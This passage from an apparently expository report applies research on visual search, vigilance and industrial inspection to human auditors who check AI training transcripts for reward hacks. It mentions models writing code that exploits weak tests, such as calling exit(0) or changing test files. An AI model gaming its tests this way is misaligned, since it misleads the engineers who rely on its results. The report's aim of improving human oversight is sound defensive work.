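Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. In each comparison, people searched both with rare targets (1% to 30% prevalence) and with targets in about half the displays (40% to 60%). The researchers reported the differences in people's criterion and sensitivity between the two conditions as Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in standard deviations.

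People's criterion was much more conservative when targets were rare (g = −1.80, 95% CI −2.14 to −1.46). The value is negative because it is the criterion for common targets minus the criterion for rare ones. Here g is measured in standard deviations of results between people, so 1.80 is not a distance on the evidence scale and cannot be added to the cut-offs in the last section. Sensitivity did not change reliably (g = 0.13, CI −0.11 to 0.37).

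Fleck and Mitroff's results illustrate such a shift. People who could not correct their answers made false alarms on 0.70% of target-free displays at 50% prevalence, 0.22% at 10%, and 0.06% at 2%. These rates and the misses in the table give the following values of d′ and c.

| Prevalence | d′ | Cut-off | Targets missed | Misses by an ideal observer with the same d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.7 | 2.5 | 10% | 3% |
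| 10% | 3.7 | 2.8 | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 3.7 | 3.2 | 31% | 20% |

The last column assumes that a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. Sensitivity (d′) is the same at every prevalence, while the cut-off rises as targets become rarer. An ideal observer would also show much of the increase in misses, although people missed more than the ideal observer at every prevalence. The exact match in d′ is partly luck, because the false-alarm rate at 2% prevalence is based on only about six errors.

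A higher cut-off in such a calculation can also result from stopping the search early, because someone who examines fewer objects reports fewer targets and makes fewer false alarms. It therefore does not prove that people demanded more evidence for each object. The steady sensitivity still suggests that rarity does not take away auditors' ability to recognise a hack, so changing how they search or what they report could recover some of the misses.

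Shifts were larger in the small studies in the meta-analysis than in the big ones, a pattern that can arise when small studies with weak results go unpublished. Caruso and colleagues think real differences between the experiments are a more likely reason, and that unpublished results would not reverse the finding. However, they included only published, peer-reviewed work and had usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified. The direction of the effect is hardly in doubt, but the true average could well be smaller than 1.80.

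The type of image, the time limit and the searcher's expertise made no reliable difference to the shift, but the gap in prevalence did. The shift grew by about 0.05 standard deviations for each extra percentage point between the two conditions. If this linear trend continued, a fall in prevalence from 1% to 0.05% would hardly change anyone's behaviour, because it is a fall of less than one percentage point. Detection theory predicts a larger change, because the ideal cut-off depends on the logarithm of the odds. With a d′ of 2, and if misses and false alarms are equally bad, the cut-off rises from 3.3 at 1% prevalence to 4.8 at 0.05%. Mitroff and Biggs's game data also followed a logarithmic curve. Most of the rare-target conditions in the meta-analysis had a prevalence between 2% and 5%, so we cannot tell from them which pattern holds for very rare hacks. The theory and the game data both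 suggest that misses keep rising as prevalence falls below 1%, and an employer planning an audit should assume that they do.

### When searchers do not learn whether they were right

In many of these experiments, the computer told people after each display whether their answer was right. Auditors rarely get such feedback. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of security staff checking identity documents, points out that a human screener would be unnecessary if someone already knew the right answers.

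Caruso and colleagues found that the criterion shifted almost one standard deviation further in studies with trial-level feedback than in studies with none. This result is weak evidence by itself, because its confidence interval runs from 0.08 to 1.86 and it was one of only two significant results among 24 such tests, when about one would be expected by chance. Feedback summaries at the end of a block of trials appeared to make no difference, but all the data on them came from a single publication.

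Experiments that repeat the same task with and without feedback give stronger evidence that feedback matters. In *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, Cox (2026) had people look for a T among Ls, with targets in 80% or 20% of displays. The 106 people who got feedback missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare, and stopped searching sooner on displays without one. The 98 who got no feedback showed no reliable change in misses or search times, but they made more false alarms when targets were rare.

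False alarms usually decrease when targets become rare, but in some experiments they increase. Levari and colleagues named this increase prevalence-induced concept change in 2018, after experiments in which people judged things one at a time without feedback. In one, people saw dots ranging from clearly blue to clearly purple and decided whether each was blue. When blue dots became infrequent, people widened their idea of "blue" and began to call some purple dots blue. The same happened when they judged whether faces looked threatening. Caruso and colleagues describe one explanation, which is that people who keep answering "no" begin to doubt their idea of the target and relax it. Feedback removes this doubt by confirming that the targets are rare.

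In tasks closer to real work, the widening of what people count as a target is weak or absent. Wolfe (2022), in *How one block of trials influences the next*, had a large group of online volunteers judge pictures of skin lesions. With feedback, rarity made them more conservative. Without it, their criterion moved slightly the other way, but the shift was not statistically significant. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, asked novices and experts to tell cancerous blood cells from normal ones. When cancerous cells were rare, both groups became more conservative with feedback, but neither shifted significantly without it.

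Auditors may be subject to the low-prevalence effect even though nobody marks their answers. Fleck and Mitroff gave participants no feedback, and those who could not correct their answers still missed 31% of rare targets. These participants knew that targets were rare because a message announced high, medium or low prevalence before every 200 displays. Feedback probably matters largely because people learn from it how rare targets are, and they can learn the same thing from instructions. An auditor who is told at the start that perhaps one transcript in 200 contains a hack may therefore become conservative without any feedback.

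Auditors who do not know the prevalence may instead start to report things they would once have passed. A call to exit(0) is hard to confuse with honest work, but other reward hacks are harder to separate, because programs range continuously from lazy ones, to ones that happen to satisfy weak tests, to ones the model wrote to exploit those tests. If the auditor in the standing example adopted a broader definition of a hack and their false-alarm rate doubled from 2% to 4%, they would produce 398 false alarms instead of 199.

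A widening definition of a reward hack could also mislead engineers about whether their repairs are working. If repairs make true hacks rarer and auditors respond by reporting milder shortcuts, the number of reports will fall by less than the number of hacks, or may not fall at all. Having auditors periodically rejudge a fixed set of old transcripts would show whether their standards had changed.

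Many auditors will learn about their false alarms but not their misses, because colleagues check only the transcripts that auditors report. None of these experiments reproduced that arrangement exactly, but two distorted feedback in the opposite direction by overstating misses, and people became more willing to report a target. This suggests that feedback limited to false alarms would make auditors less willing to report hacks, in addition to any effect of rarity.

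Feedback can also affect later work. In the skin-lesion study, people who had just finished a set with few diseased lesions and full feedback were less willing to call lesions diseased in the next set, regardless of how common diseased lesions were in it. An employer who trains auditors on marked examples should therefore avoid making nearly all of the examples clean.

### Remedies that do not plant targets

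Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007) tried to reduce the misses in seven experiments, reported in *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (Peltier and Becker, 2017) lists what Wolfe's team tried: having people search in pairs, forcing them to answer more slowly, putting several targets in some displays, and having people look for common and rare kinds of target at the same time. None of these helped people find rare targets. Only short bursts of displays with many targets and feedback did, but they also increased false alarms.

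The slowing rule is the most relevant to audits, because a minimum reading time is an obvious requirement to impose. When experimenters gave people "speeding tickets" for very fast answers, the people still missed many rare targets. Fleck and Mitroff objected that they may have waited before starting to search, or been distracted by keeping track of time. Caruso and colleagues cite earlier work in which forced delays reduced the shift in criterion. The evidence on slowing people down is mixed. Fleck and Mitroff's objection applies equally to auditors, who can satisfy a minimum reading time by leaving a transcript open while they do something else.

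Two separate readings may reduce misses even where having two people work together does not. *Double reading reduces miss errors in low prevalence search* (Kunar, Watson and Taylor-Phillips, 2021) reports a benefit. If two auditors each had an independent 30% chance of missing a hack, both would miss it only 9% of the time. In practice they would miss more, because a hack that looks innocent to one auditor is likely to look innocent to the other. A second reading also doubles the hours, and both readers still face rare targets.

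Warnings have not solved the problem either. Fleck and Mitroff told people that targets would be rare and urged them not to answer "no target" automatically, but the 31% miss rate came from people who had heard this warning. Showing people where they have looked has not reliably helped. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* reports one experiment in which this feedback appeared to help, followed by three with changed feedback or images in which it did not help and sometimes did harm. A tool that highlights the parts of a transcript an auditor has not yet viewed would be similar, although it might work better because skipped passages are easier to identify in text.

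Some researchers have changed people's behaviour by giving them false feedback. Caruso and colleagues describe an experiment by Schwark and colleagues (2012), who told people that some of their correct "no target" answers were misses, after which people found more of the rare targets. Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota exaggerated the number of misses in summaries given to people who searched mammograms, and those people became too ready to report cancer. An employer could do the same to auditors, but this would mean deceiving them, and they would raise more false alarms as well as find more hacks.

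In *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy*, Taylor and colleagues (2022) tested "similarity search", in which people pick out the object that looks most like the target in every display, whether or not a target is there. In three experiments with about 40 people each, people with ordinary instructions missed many more targets when targets were rare, but the researchers could not detect this effect in people who used similarity search. A plausible reason is that people using similarity search cannot answer "nothing here", so they have to compare the objects in every display and do not need to decide how much evidence is enough.

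An audit eventually needs a yes-or-no decision. Gillies and Kosovicheva (2025), in *Reducing The Low Prevalence Effect*, point out that real searches often end in one, such as whether a bag contains a threat, and ask whether similarity search also helps with these decisions. If auditors picked out the most suspicious passage in each transcript and then decided whether it was a hack, they would again have to choose how much evidence is enough, and the rarity of hacks could again lead them to require more.

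It might work better to have one person compare transcripts and another decide which ones contain hacks. Suppose an auditor reads the 10,000 transcripts in 200 batches of 50 and names the most suspicious one in each batch, without saying whether it contains a hack. With a d′ of 2, the 200 named transcripts would contain about 20 of the 50 hacks. This is nearly as many as the ideal auditor finds when a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, and far more than the two or three found when the errors are equally bad. A second person would then judge whether each named transcript contains a hack, at a prevalence of about 10% instead of 0.5%. This person would still miss some hacks, since people in the experiments missed 16% to 19% of targets at that prevalence. Nobody in these experiments tried this scheme on transcripts, and the first auditor would still have to read all 10,000 and could skim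 past a hack.

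## Laboratory experiments on long review sessions

An auditor who works through the standing example in long sessions does most of the reading well after each session begins. Psychologists have studied detection over long sessions since the 1940s, mainly with vigilance tasks, in which people watch a stream of events for an occasional target. Detection usually falls as the session goes on, but in most of these tasks, unlike in an audit, a machine sets the pace and the target disappears within seconds.

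### Mackworth's clock

In 1948 Norman Mackworth described experiments in which people watched a clock-like dial for up to two hours. The hand moved in equal steps, and people had to report the rare double steps. According to the review *The vigilance decrement* (2025), they detected reliably fewer of these after the first half hour. Other laboratories found the same pattern. In three sets of results with about 30 targets an hour, the detection rate fell from about 85% to 75% in one, and from around 70% to just over 50% in the other two.

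*Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection* puts much of the fall within the first 20 to 35 minutes, with half of it in the first 15. If audits follow the same pattern, shortening the working day from eight hours to six would help little, because auditors would still do nearly all their reading after the first 35 minutes.

Breaks look more promising. Mackworth reduced or removed the fall in detection by giving people half an hour off, interrupting them with a telephone call, or telling them how well they were doing. Urging them to be especially attentive had no effect. In a 1958 experiment by Jenkins, even a 30-second interruption every five minutes made the fall much smaller. For an auditor, this would mean a half-minute pause after each transcript, or about 83 hours of pauses over the whole set. In *Vigilance Decrement Measurement, Prediction, and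 Intervention Design in Safety-Critical Environments*, Prendez (2026) reviewed 52 studies of remedies and judged breaks and changes of task to be among the most sustainable in real workplaces. The most sustainable remedies may not be the ones that restore the most detection.

Feedback is harder to recommend. It helped Mackworth's watchers, but in the search experiments, people who got feedback after each display tended to become less willing to report a target when targets were rare. An auditor who learns after nearly every transcript that it was clean might stay more alert but also become less willing to report a hack.

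### Three ways to find fewer hacks

An auditor who starts to find fewer hacks may have raised the cut-off, lost sensitivity, or had more attentional lapses, in which the response does not depend on the transcript. The table starts from an auditor with a d′ of 2 and a cut-off of 2.15, who finds 22 of the 50 hacks. Each change is large enough to reduce that to about 15. The last column gives the share the same auditor would find if the hacks were obvious (a starting d′ of 4).

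| Change during the session | Hacks found, of 50 | False alarms | Share of obvious hacks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 157 | 97% |
| Cut-off rises to 2.5 | 15 | 62 | 93% |
| Sensitivity falls by a fifth | 15 | 157 | 85% |
| Auditor lapses on a third of transcripts and calls them clean | 15 | 105 | 65% |

An employer who saw only the 15 hacks could not tell which change had happened, but the remedies differ. New instructions or payoffs can lower a cut-off, but lost sensitivity requires rest or better tools. During a lapse, an auditor is as likely to miss a call to exit(0) as a subtle hack. A second reader should be especially useful against lapses, because two people will rarely lapse on the same transcript.

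### The dispute between criterion and sensitivity

Psychologists have argued since 1963 about which of these changes causes the vigilance decrement. That year, Broadbent and Gregory applied signal detection theory to the problem and concluded that people's criterion becomes more conservative with time, even though the detection rate in their experiment did not fall. In 1965 they showed people flashes 3.5 seconds apart, some slightly brighter than the rest, and asked after each one whether it was a target and whether they were sure. They again found no drop in d′.

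Jane Mackworth and Taylor reached the opposite conclusion, also in 1963. Their clock hand moved continuously, and the target was a brief pause. Sensitivity fell as the session went on, even in a forced-choice version, where people do not decide whether to report a target, so their criterion does not affect the result.

Later evidence favoured Broadbent and Gregory. By 1977 Swets, one of the developers of signal detection theory, had reviewed dozens of experiments. He found that a stricter criterion almost always explained at least part of the fall in detection, and often all of it. Significant losses of sensitivity were less common and amounted to about 20%.

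In a 1979 review of earlier experiments, Parasuraman found that sensitivity fell only when events came quickly and people had to compare each one with a standard held in memory. He then tested this with sounds presented 15 or 30 times a minute for 45 minutes. Some people listened for a tone hidden in a burst of noise, which they could judge from the sound alone. Others listened for a tone slightly louder than usual, which they had to judge from memory. Hits and false alarms declined in all four conditions, but sensitivity (d′) fell only for people who judged loudness at the fast rate.

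Whether an auditor works at a fast rate depends on what counts as an event. The losses Parasuraman found began at about 24 events a minute. If each transcript is one event, an auditor who spends five minutes on each works 120 times slower than that. But someone scrolling through command output may pass 24 lines in a minute and have to compare many of them with a remembered idea of normal code.

Other evidence also makes the boundary less certain. In 1995 See, Howe, Warm and Dember combined 138 conditions from 42 studies and found a loss of sensitivity in the great majority, including many slow tasks. More recently, *Examining the Role of Task Requirements* compared tasks that need memory with tasks that do not, after matching them for difficulty and visual demands. The decrement was equally large in both.

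### Losses of sensitivity that may not be real

Some of the apparent losses in sensitivity come from how d′ is calculated. Suppose an auditor with a constant d′ of 4 reads 100 clean transcripts in each half of a session, along with enough hacked ones to measure the hit rate. If the auditor's cut-off rises from 2.5 in the first half to 3.5 in the second, the hit rate falls from 93% to 69%. The auditor will probably make no false alarms in either half, because the expected numbers are 0.6 and 0.02. A false-alarm rate of zero would make the calculated d′ infinite, so researchers commonly enter half a false alarm instead. The calculated d′ then falls from 4.1 to 3.1, even though the auditor can still tell hacks from clean transcripts as well as before.

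Thomson, Besner and Smilek made this objection in 2016 and tested it with words. People had to respond to the names of four-legged animals. For one group, all the other words named ordinary objects, which hardly anyone mistakes for animals. The other group also saw lures, the names of creatures without four legs, as often as targets. When the researchers analysed all the responses together, both groups seemed to lose sensitivity. When they compared only targets with lures, which people did confuse, the criterion still became more conservative but the loss of sensitivity disappeared.

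Fraulini and colleagues disputed the theory and methods behind this argument in 2017, and *The vigilance decrement* also considers it unwarranted to reject sensitivity losses entirely. The argument applies mainly to short, easy tasks with very few false alarms, whereas many of Mackworth and Taylor's conditions produced plenty of them. *Beyond detection rate* (2025) accepts the measurement problem and proposes making people readier to report targets, for example through instructions or rewards, so that they produce enough false alarms to measure. Likewise, a calculated fall in auditors' d′ means little if it rests on two or three false alarms.

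### Curves that separate lapses from the rest

Hits and false alarms provide only two numbers, too few to estimate a cut-off, a sensitivity and a lapse rate. McCarley and Yamani (2021) got more information by comparing responses to signals of different strengths in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*. The share of "yes" answers forms an S-shaped curve when plotted against signal strength. A stricter cut-off moves the curve sideways, and lower sensitivity makes it less steep. Lapses lower the top of the curve, because an inattentive person misses even the strongest signals.

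McCarley and Yamani fitted such curves to the first and last parts of a visual task done by 99 young adults. By the last part, participants had a more conservative criterion, lower sensitivity and more lapses. Later work with the same method has found less support for a loss of sensitivity. In 2022, Román-Caballero and colleagues reanalysed a large data set that had seemed to show such a loss, and found evidence of lapses instead. In a 2023 online experiment, Gyles, McCarley and Yamani found changes in the criterion, lapses and how often inattentive people guessed "yes".

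Two conference reports from one laboratory differ on whether sensitivity declines over a session, and the question remains unsettled. Skinner, Ruacho and colleagues (2025), in *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement*, had 56 people watch a stream of images and press a key when one stayed on the screen for 1.2 seconds instead of 0.8. Over time, people became more conservative (less willing to report a target) and less sensitive (worse at telling targets from other images). Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, used a similar task but required an answer, "short" or "long", for every image, which let them distinguish a missed target from a failure to respond. People again became more conservative, but their sensitivity, measured as d′, did not change reliably. Failures to respond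 became more common but did not explain the shift in criterion.

The shift in criterion is therefore the best-supported change, and lapses also have good recent support. These findings are a reason to use graded answers in audits. Auditors could rate each transcript from "certainly clean" to "certainly hacked", as Broadbent and Gregory's participants rated their confidence, and the employer could follow up doubtful transcripts as well as those reported as hacked. Ratings can drift during a session, but they record some suspicions that would be lost in a yes-or-no answer.

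### How rarity and time combine

Baddeley and Colquhoun (1969), in *Signal Probability and Vigilance*, varied target rarity and time on task. People watched a row of six discs appear every two seconds for 40 minutes and reported any row in which one disc was slightly larger. Targets appeared in 2%, 6%, 18%, 24% or 36% of rows, with a separate group for each rate.

When targets were rarer, people detected a smaller share of them and made fewer false alarms. Both rates also tended to fall as the session went on. Sensitivity, averaged across the groups, did not change with time, but the criterion became somewhat more conservative, and more so where targets were rarer. A long session therefore made the effect of rarity worse.

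The interaction is less certain than the two separate effects. At 2% prevalence, each person saw only about 24 targets in the whole session, or about five in each of the five periods compared. At 0.5%, the prevalence in the standing example, each person would have seen six. Skinner and colleagues (2025) compared prevalences of 10%, 15% and 20% and found that the decrement persisted at all three, but that range is narrow and far above what an auditor would meet.

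One explanation for the shift is that people are still learning how rare the targets are. Craig proposed in 1978 that people start by overestimating the number of targets, then report fewer until their reports roughly match the actual number. Results from 30 published studies fitted this pattern. On this account, part of the vigilance decrement is the low-prevalence effect developing over the session.

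Auditors would learn how rare hacks are much more slowly than participants in vigilance experiments learn the signal rate. At five minutes per transcript and a prevalence of 0.5%, an auditor encounters about one hack every 17 hours. Someone who expects one transcript in 20 to contain a hack would have to read about 60 clean ones in a row, which takes five hours, before being surprised. Their criterion for flagging a transcript could keep rising over days, long after the half hour in which the classic vigilance decrement appears.

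An experienced auditor who already knows that hacks are rare might show no such drift within a session, but could still miss hacks because they would be conservative from the first transcript. An employer who wants to know whether auditors miss hacks therefore has to measure the share of hacks they catch, as well as how that share changes during a session.

### Why detection falls, and what that implies for reading code

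According to Grier (2003), researchers traditionally regarded vigilance tasks as tedious but undemanding, and blamed the decrement on too little stimulation. Underload accounts still hold that a monotonous task leaves the mind free to wander. Depletion accounts, by contrast, hold that sustained watching is hard work that uses up limited mental resources. A motivational view is that paying attention to a task means giving up the chance to think about something else, and that people's thoughts increasingly turn elsewhere when watching brings little reward.

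These accounts imply different risks for code auditors. If effort depletes attention, difficult programs should exhaust the auditor fastest, and extra pay should do little to help. If boredom is the cause, an intricate program may hold attention well, and the risk is greatest after dozens of near-identical solutions to an easy exercise. On the opportunity-cost account, rarity itself causes inattention, because an auditor who finds one hack in 17 hours gets almost no result from the effort.

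None of these accounts explains all the results. *Vigilance decrement and mind-wandering in sustained attention tasks* describes an experiment in which people pressed a key for most items but had to hold back for a few. When the task was demanding, they held back correctly 59% of the time at first and 50% by the end. When it was easy, they held back correctly about 65% of the time throughout. Depletion predicts this pattern, but failing to stop a habitual key press is more like a slip of the finger than failing to recognise a hack.

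*Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement* (Esterman, Grosso and colleagues, 2016) found that the prospect of a reward weakened the decline in performance over time, which is hard to explain if people had simply run out of resources. The researchers had earlier found that steady rewards and penalties improved performance overall but did not stop it from declining, and they noticed that under such a scheme people have less left to win as the task goes on. For auditors, a bonus that remains available until the last transcript might therefore work better than a flat hourly rate, if the employer can tell who has earned it.

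*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* finds evidence for both overload and underload, and notes that performance does not always decline with time. *Strategy and Motivation, Rather Than Fatigue, Drive Age-Related Differences* reports that people vary widely in how well they sustain attention. An experiment's average is therefore a poor guide to how long a particular auditor should work.

### Vigilance tasks that require thought

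Most vigilance experiments use simple judgements of brightness, size or duration. Fewer require people to think about numbers or words, and their results vary widely. *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task* (Gyles, Yamani and McCarley) describes experiments from 1984 in which people watched pairs of digits. Detection fell over time when a target was any pair differing by no more than one, but rose when the digits also had to add up to between 4 and 14. The harder rule seemed to prevent the decline, but another laboratory could not reproduce the rise.

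In their own experiment, Gyles and colleagues analysed data from 180 people who played the part of cybersecurity officers. Every 1.5 seconds, participants saw a set of four three-digit numbers and judged whether it represented normal activity or an attack. The numbers averaged 490 for normal activity and 510 for an attack. A fifth of the sets were attacks, and the session lasted 12 minutes.

Detection fell by only about one percentage point between the first and last four minutes. The estimated lapse rate rose from about 5% to 7%, and people who had lapsed became less likely to guess that there was an attack. But participants' estimates of the averages became slightly more accurate, which offset some of the harm to detection, and the cut-off did not change.

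Gyles and colleagues suggest that the cut-off was stable because people could remember it in words, as "above 500", and did not have to learn it from experience. Auditors could use a similar written rule, such as reporting any program that changes a test file without being asked to. Such a rule would cover only hacks that someone has thought of, and an auditor whose attention has lapsed will not apply it.

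The result may also depend on how common the targets were. A 2019 experiment by Claypoole and colleagues used pairs of digits, with targets in 2% of events or fewer, and detection dropped by about 35 percentage points between the first six minutes and the next six. The 1984 experiments had targets in 10% of events or fewer, and detection fell by ten points or more in several versions of the task. The experiment with the most reassuring result had by far the most targets, but these studies differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of rarity.

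### When the auditor sets the pace

An auditor whose mind wanders can scroll back through the transcript, but a person who looks away from Mackworth's clock for two seconds may miss a target for good. Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline over time when targets stay in view. If this applied fully to transcripts, the vigilance decrement would be a minor problem for audits.

It probably applies only in part. A hack stays on the screen until the auditor closes the transcript, and after that nobody is likely to look at it again. An auditor can recover from a lapse only by noticing it, and someone who has read a page without taking it in may not notice. Auditors who set their own pace can also read faster when they are tired. With the random-search formula and a τ of five minutes, cutting the reading time from five minutes to four reduces the chance of reaching the hack from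 63% to 55%, even if the auditor's judgement has not declined.

Mohney (1986), in *Age and vigilance*, separated the effect of controlling the pace from the effect of the pace itself. Forty-eight people, working in pairs but in separate rooms, watched a bar of lights for an hour. Usually two lights flashed. The target was a third light, which flashed with them roughly one time in 120. One member of each pair could speed up or slow down the flashes. The other saw the same flashes but could not control them, and neither knew about the arrangement.

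People who controlled the pace missed 5.3% of the targets, while their partners missed 13.9%. Since both saw the same flashes at the same speed, the benefit came from having control, perhaps because people could slow the display when they felt their attention slipping. Misses still increased over the hour. The flashes were as brief as in classic vigilance experiments, so the experiment did not test whether being able to look again helps.

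Mohney reviews older experiments with mixed results on whether performance falls less over time when people set their own pace. In 1961 Wilkinson found that people detected more targets when they set the pace, but their performance fell further over time. In 1962 Colquhoun found that performance on an inspection task fell equally whether or not people set the pace. In 1979 Drury, Morawski and Tsao had people inspect computer printouts, which are closer to transcripts than lights or clock hands. People chose good search times when they set the time themselves, and performance fell more when the experimenters set it.

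People may also stay accurate when the pace changes on judgements that take more thought. *The effects of pacing on complex decision-making inspection performance* reports that 12 people trained to sort a simulated product into four quality grades maintained their accuracy under six pacing conditions. With so few people, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. It also varied the pace of the work rather than the length of the session.

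None of these experiments had people spend minutes on each item, at their own pace, for several hours, with targets in fewer than one item in a hundred. The safest inference is that the performance of auditors who control their pace will decline less than that of people watching a clock, but that they will still have lapses and may read more hastily. An employer can check for haste without knowing where the hacks are, by recording how long each transcript stays open and which parts the auditor scrolls past. Shuffling the transcripts is also a useful precaution, because if auditors read them in training order, the outputs from one stage might all fall at the end of a session, and a flaw that the model exploited only at that stage would get the least attentive reading.

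## Field studies of factory, airport and hospital inspectors

Factory inspectors, airport screeners and radiologists are trained to look for rare targets, and missing one has real consequences. Studies suggest that, like laboratory volunteers, they miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Long sessions seem to harm their detection less than the classic vigilance experiments predict. As a session goes on, they mostly become faster and less willing to report a target.

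### How often factory inspectors are wrong

See and colleagues cite a 1975 finding that most inspection tasks have error rates of 20% to 30%, and note that misses are much more common than false alarms. The auditor in the running example, who misses 20% of the hacks, would be a fairly typical inspector.

Inspectors do not necessarily find many more defects when the stakes are high. For See's *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts*, 82 inspectors from the US nuclear weapons programme checked 140 parts for eight kinds of defect. They rejected 85% of the defective parts, not much above the industry average of 80%, but they rejected 35% of the good ones too. These rates correspond to a d′ of about 1.4. An auditor with the same rates would find 42 or 43 of the 50 hacks and wrongly report nearly 3,500 clean transcripts.

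See's study also used inspectors' confidence ratings to decide which parts to inspect again. This was neither an effective nor an efficient way to improve accuracy, so an employer should test auditors' confidence ratings before relying on them.

Repeated inspection has a better record, but the second inspection usually adds less than the first. *Signal Detection Theory in the Analysis and Optimisation of Industrial Inspection Tasks* (Embrey, 1976) describes a case in which a first inspection of ball bearings found 63% of the defects and a second found another 16%. If the second inspection had caught 63% of the remaining defects, it would have added 23%. Defects that survive one inspection are probably harder to see, and the same is likely true of reward hacks.

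### Defect rates and detection in factories

In 1968 Harris gave four groups of inspectors a scanning task with a different defect rate for each group. Inspectors found a smaller share of the defects when defects were rarer. Baker and Schuck reanalysed the results in 1975, found no significant difference in d′, and concluded that Harris was wrong to say accuracy had fallen. Embrey points out that they and Harris meant different things by accuracy. On Embrey's reading, the inspectors set a stricter cut-off for calling an item defective when defects were rare, as detection theory predicts.

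Fox and Haslegrave (1969) studied the inspection of screws in a factory. When the screws were stationary, which is more like reviewing transcripts, the share of faulty screws that inspectors found rose linearly with the fault rate. When a conveyor carried the screws past at 52 feet a minute, the fault rate made no significant difference, perhaps because the speed of the belt mattered much more.

In an early study by Wallack and Adams (1969), by contrast, inspectors did not appear to adjust their criteria to the defect rate. The seven inspectors checked electrical cables in batches with 5% to 35% defects, but they had trained on only some of these rates. Embrey also has several objections to the analysis. For example, the researchers used an approximation for inspectors who made no false alarms, which inflated some values of d′.

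Embrey considers Drury and Addison (1973) the best of the early applications of detection theory to inspection, partly because its data came from 23 weeks of ordinary production. Inspectors in a glassworks checked every colour television tube, an expensive product, and special examiners rechecked a sample. Partway through, the company moved the examiners closer to the inspectors, who then heard about their mistakes much sooner. After that, the inspectors' sensitivity rose, and their criterion began to follow the fault rate as the formula for β prescribes.

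Fast feedback may have taught the inspectors how common faults were. But there was no comparison group, the analysis pooled all the inspectors, and the examiners could make mistakes too. As another explanation, Drury and Addison suggested that inspectors may have adjusted their standards to keep the share of faulty tubes among those they passed roughly constant, because managers judged them partly on that share.

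A fixed limit on the share of passed transcripts that contain a hack would be a poor target for auditors. Suppose an employer accepts one hack in every 400 passed transcripts. If 5% of all transcripts contain a hack, the auditor has to find about 95% of the hacks to meet the target. If only 0.5% do, finding half of them is enough. As hacks become rarer, an auditor can miss a growing share of them, still meet the target, and appear to perform equally well.

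### Pressure from colleagues and unclear standards

Factory inspectors' decisions also depend on the people around them. In a hosiery factory that Embrey describes, inspectors sorted faulty goods into rejects and items that their workmates could mend. The menders earned much more from mendable items, and the inspectors classified virtually every fault as mendable. An auditor who flags a hack may likewise create work for the engineers they sit with, or delay their training run. This is a reason to have auditors report to someone outside the team whose environments they check.

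Unclear standards can cause equally large differences. In a 1942 case, some fabric inspectors rejected 53% of the product while others in the same group rejected 13%, because some had not been told that the specification allowed a tolerance of 3 millimetres. Reward hacks have no measurable tolerance, so auditors need worked examples of both lazy solutions and hacks. Without them, audit reports will partly reflect each auditor's own definition of a hack.

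### Factory work over long sessions

There was little evidence of a vigilance decrement in factories when Embrey wrote. In 1969 Smith and Lucaccini maintained that nobody had demonstrated one in an industrial setting. Belt (1971) had the same people do a laboratory vigilance task and a realistic simulation of factory inspection. Their performance declined during the laboratory task but not during the simulation, which they seemed to find more motivating.

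Performance did decline in other simulations. In a 1972 experiment, people who inspected printed circuit boards for 70 minutes got worse in a quiet room but not in louder ones. See and colleagues cite advice to limit continuous visual inspection to two hours, much longer than the half hour it took Mackworth's watchers to decline.

### Rare threats at airports

Hopkin's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes an experiment that Wolfe and colleagues published in 2013. Newly trained US airport officers searched five sets of images. Banned objects were rare in the first three sets, common in the fourth and rare again in the fifth. The officers were better at finding them in the fourth set, and some of the improvement carried over to the fifth.

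Training had therefore not removed the low-prevalence effect. The carry-over is harder to interpret because the officers had also had more practice by the fifth set. They were new to the job and taking a test, so the experiment cannot show what experienced officers do at a checkpoint.

*Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) describes a laboratory experiment in which 71 screeners, with about two years' experience on average, searched X-ray images of cabin bags for guns, knives and bombs. They took two one-hour tests several weeks apart. Half the bags contained a threat in one test, and one in eight did in the other. The screeners had a lower hit rate and a lower false-alarm rate when threats were rarer.

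Buser told the screeners how common threats would be, but their criterion for reporting one still took time to adjust. Between the first and second 20 minutes, they became more willing to report a threat in the test with many threats and less willing in the test with few. The criterion was stable after that. Telling auditors the expected rate of hacks may therefore have only part of its effect immediately, and the rest may develop as they read one clean transcript after another.

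Ordinary d′ came out higher when threats were rare, although it is implausible that the screeners became better at recognising threats for that reason. Buser's explanation is that threats vary more than harmless bags do, so the two bell curves have different widths. The estimated ratio of the clean curve's standard deviation to the threat curve's was 0.65. A measure called d<sub>a</sub> allows for this:

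d<sub>a</sub> = √(2/(1 + s²)) × [z(hit rate) − s × z(false-alarm rate)]

Here s is the ratio of the two standard deviations. When s is 1, d<sub>a</sub> equals d′. Suppose s is 0.65 and the peaks are two units apart, measured in standard deviations of the clean curve. If the cut-off rises from 1 to 2, the hit rate falls from 74% to 50% and the false-alarm rate from 16% to 2%. Ordinary d′ then rises from 1.65 to 2, although the curves have not moved. Because reward hacks also vary widely, an employer who used ordinary d′ could wrongly conclude that auditors recognise hacks better when hacks are rare.

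### The European 20-minute limit

European rules limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray screening, after which they take a 10-minute break or do another task. According to Buser, the limit probably comes from laboratory vigilance research, although the only support for this is a conversation with an airport security expert. Many airports would prefer longer sessions, particularly those that have moved screening to remote rooms and lose time whenever staff change places.

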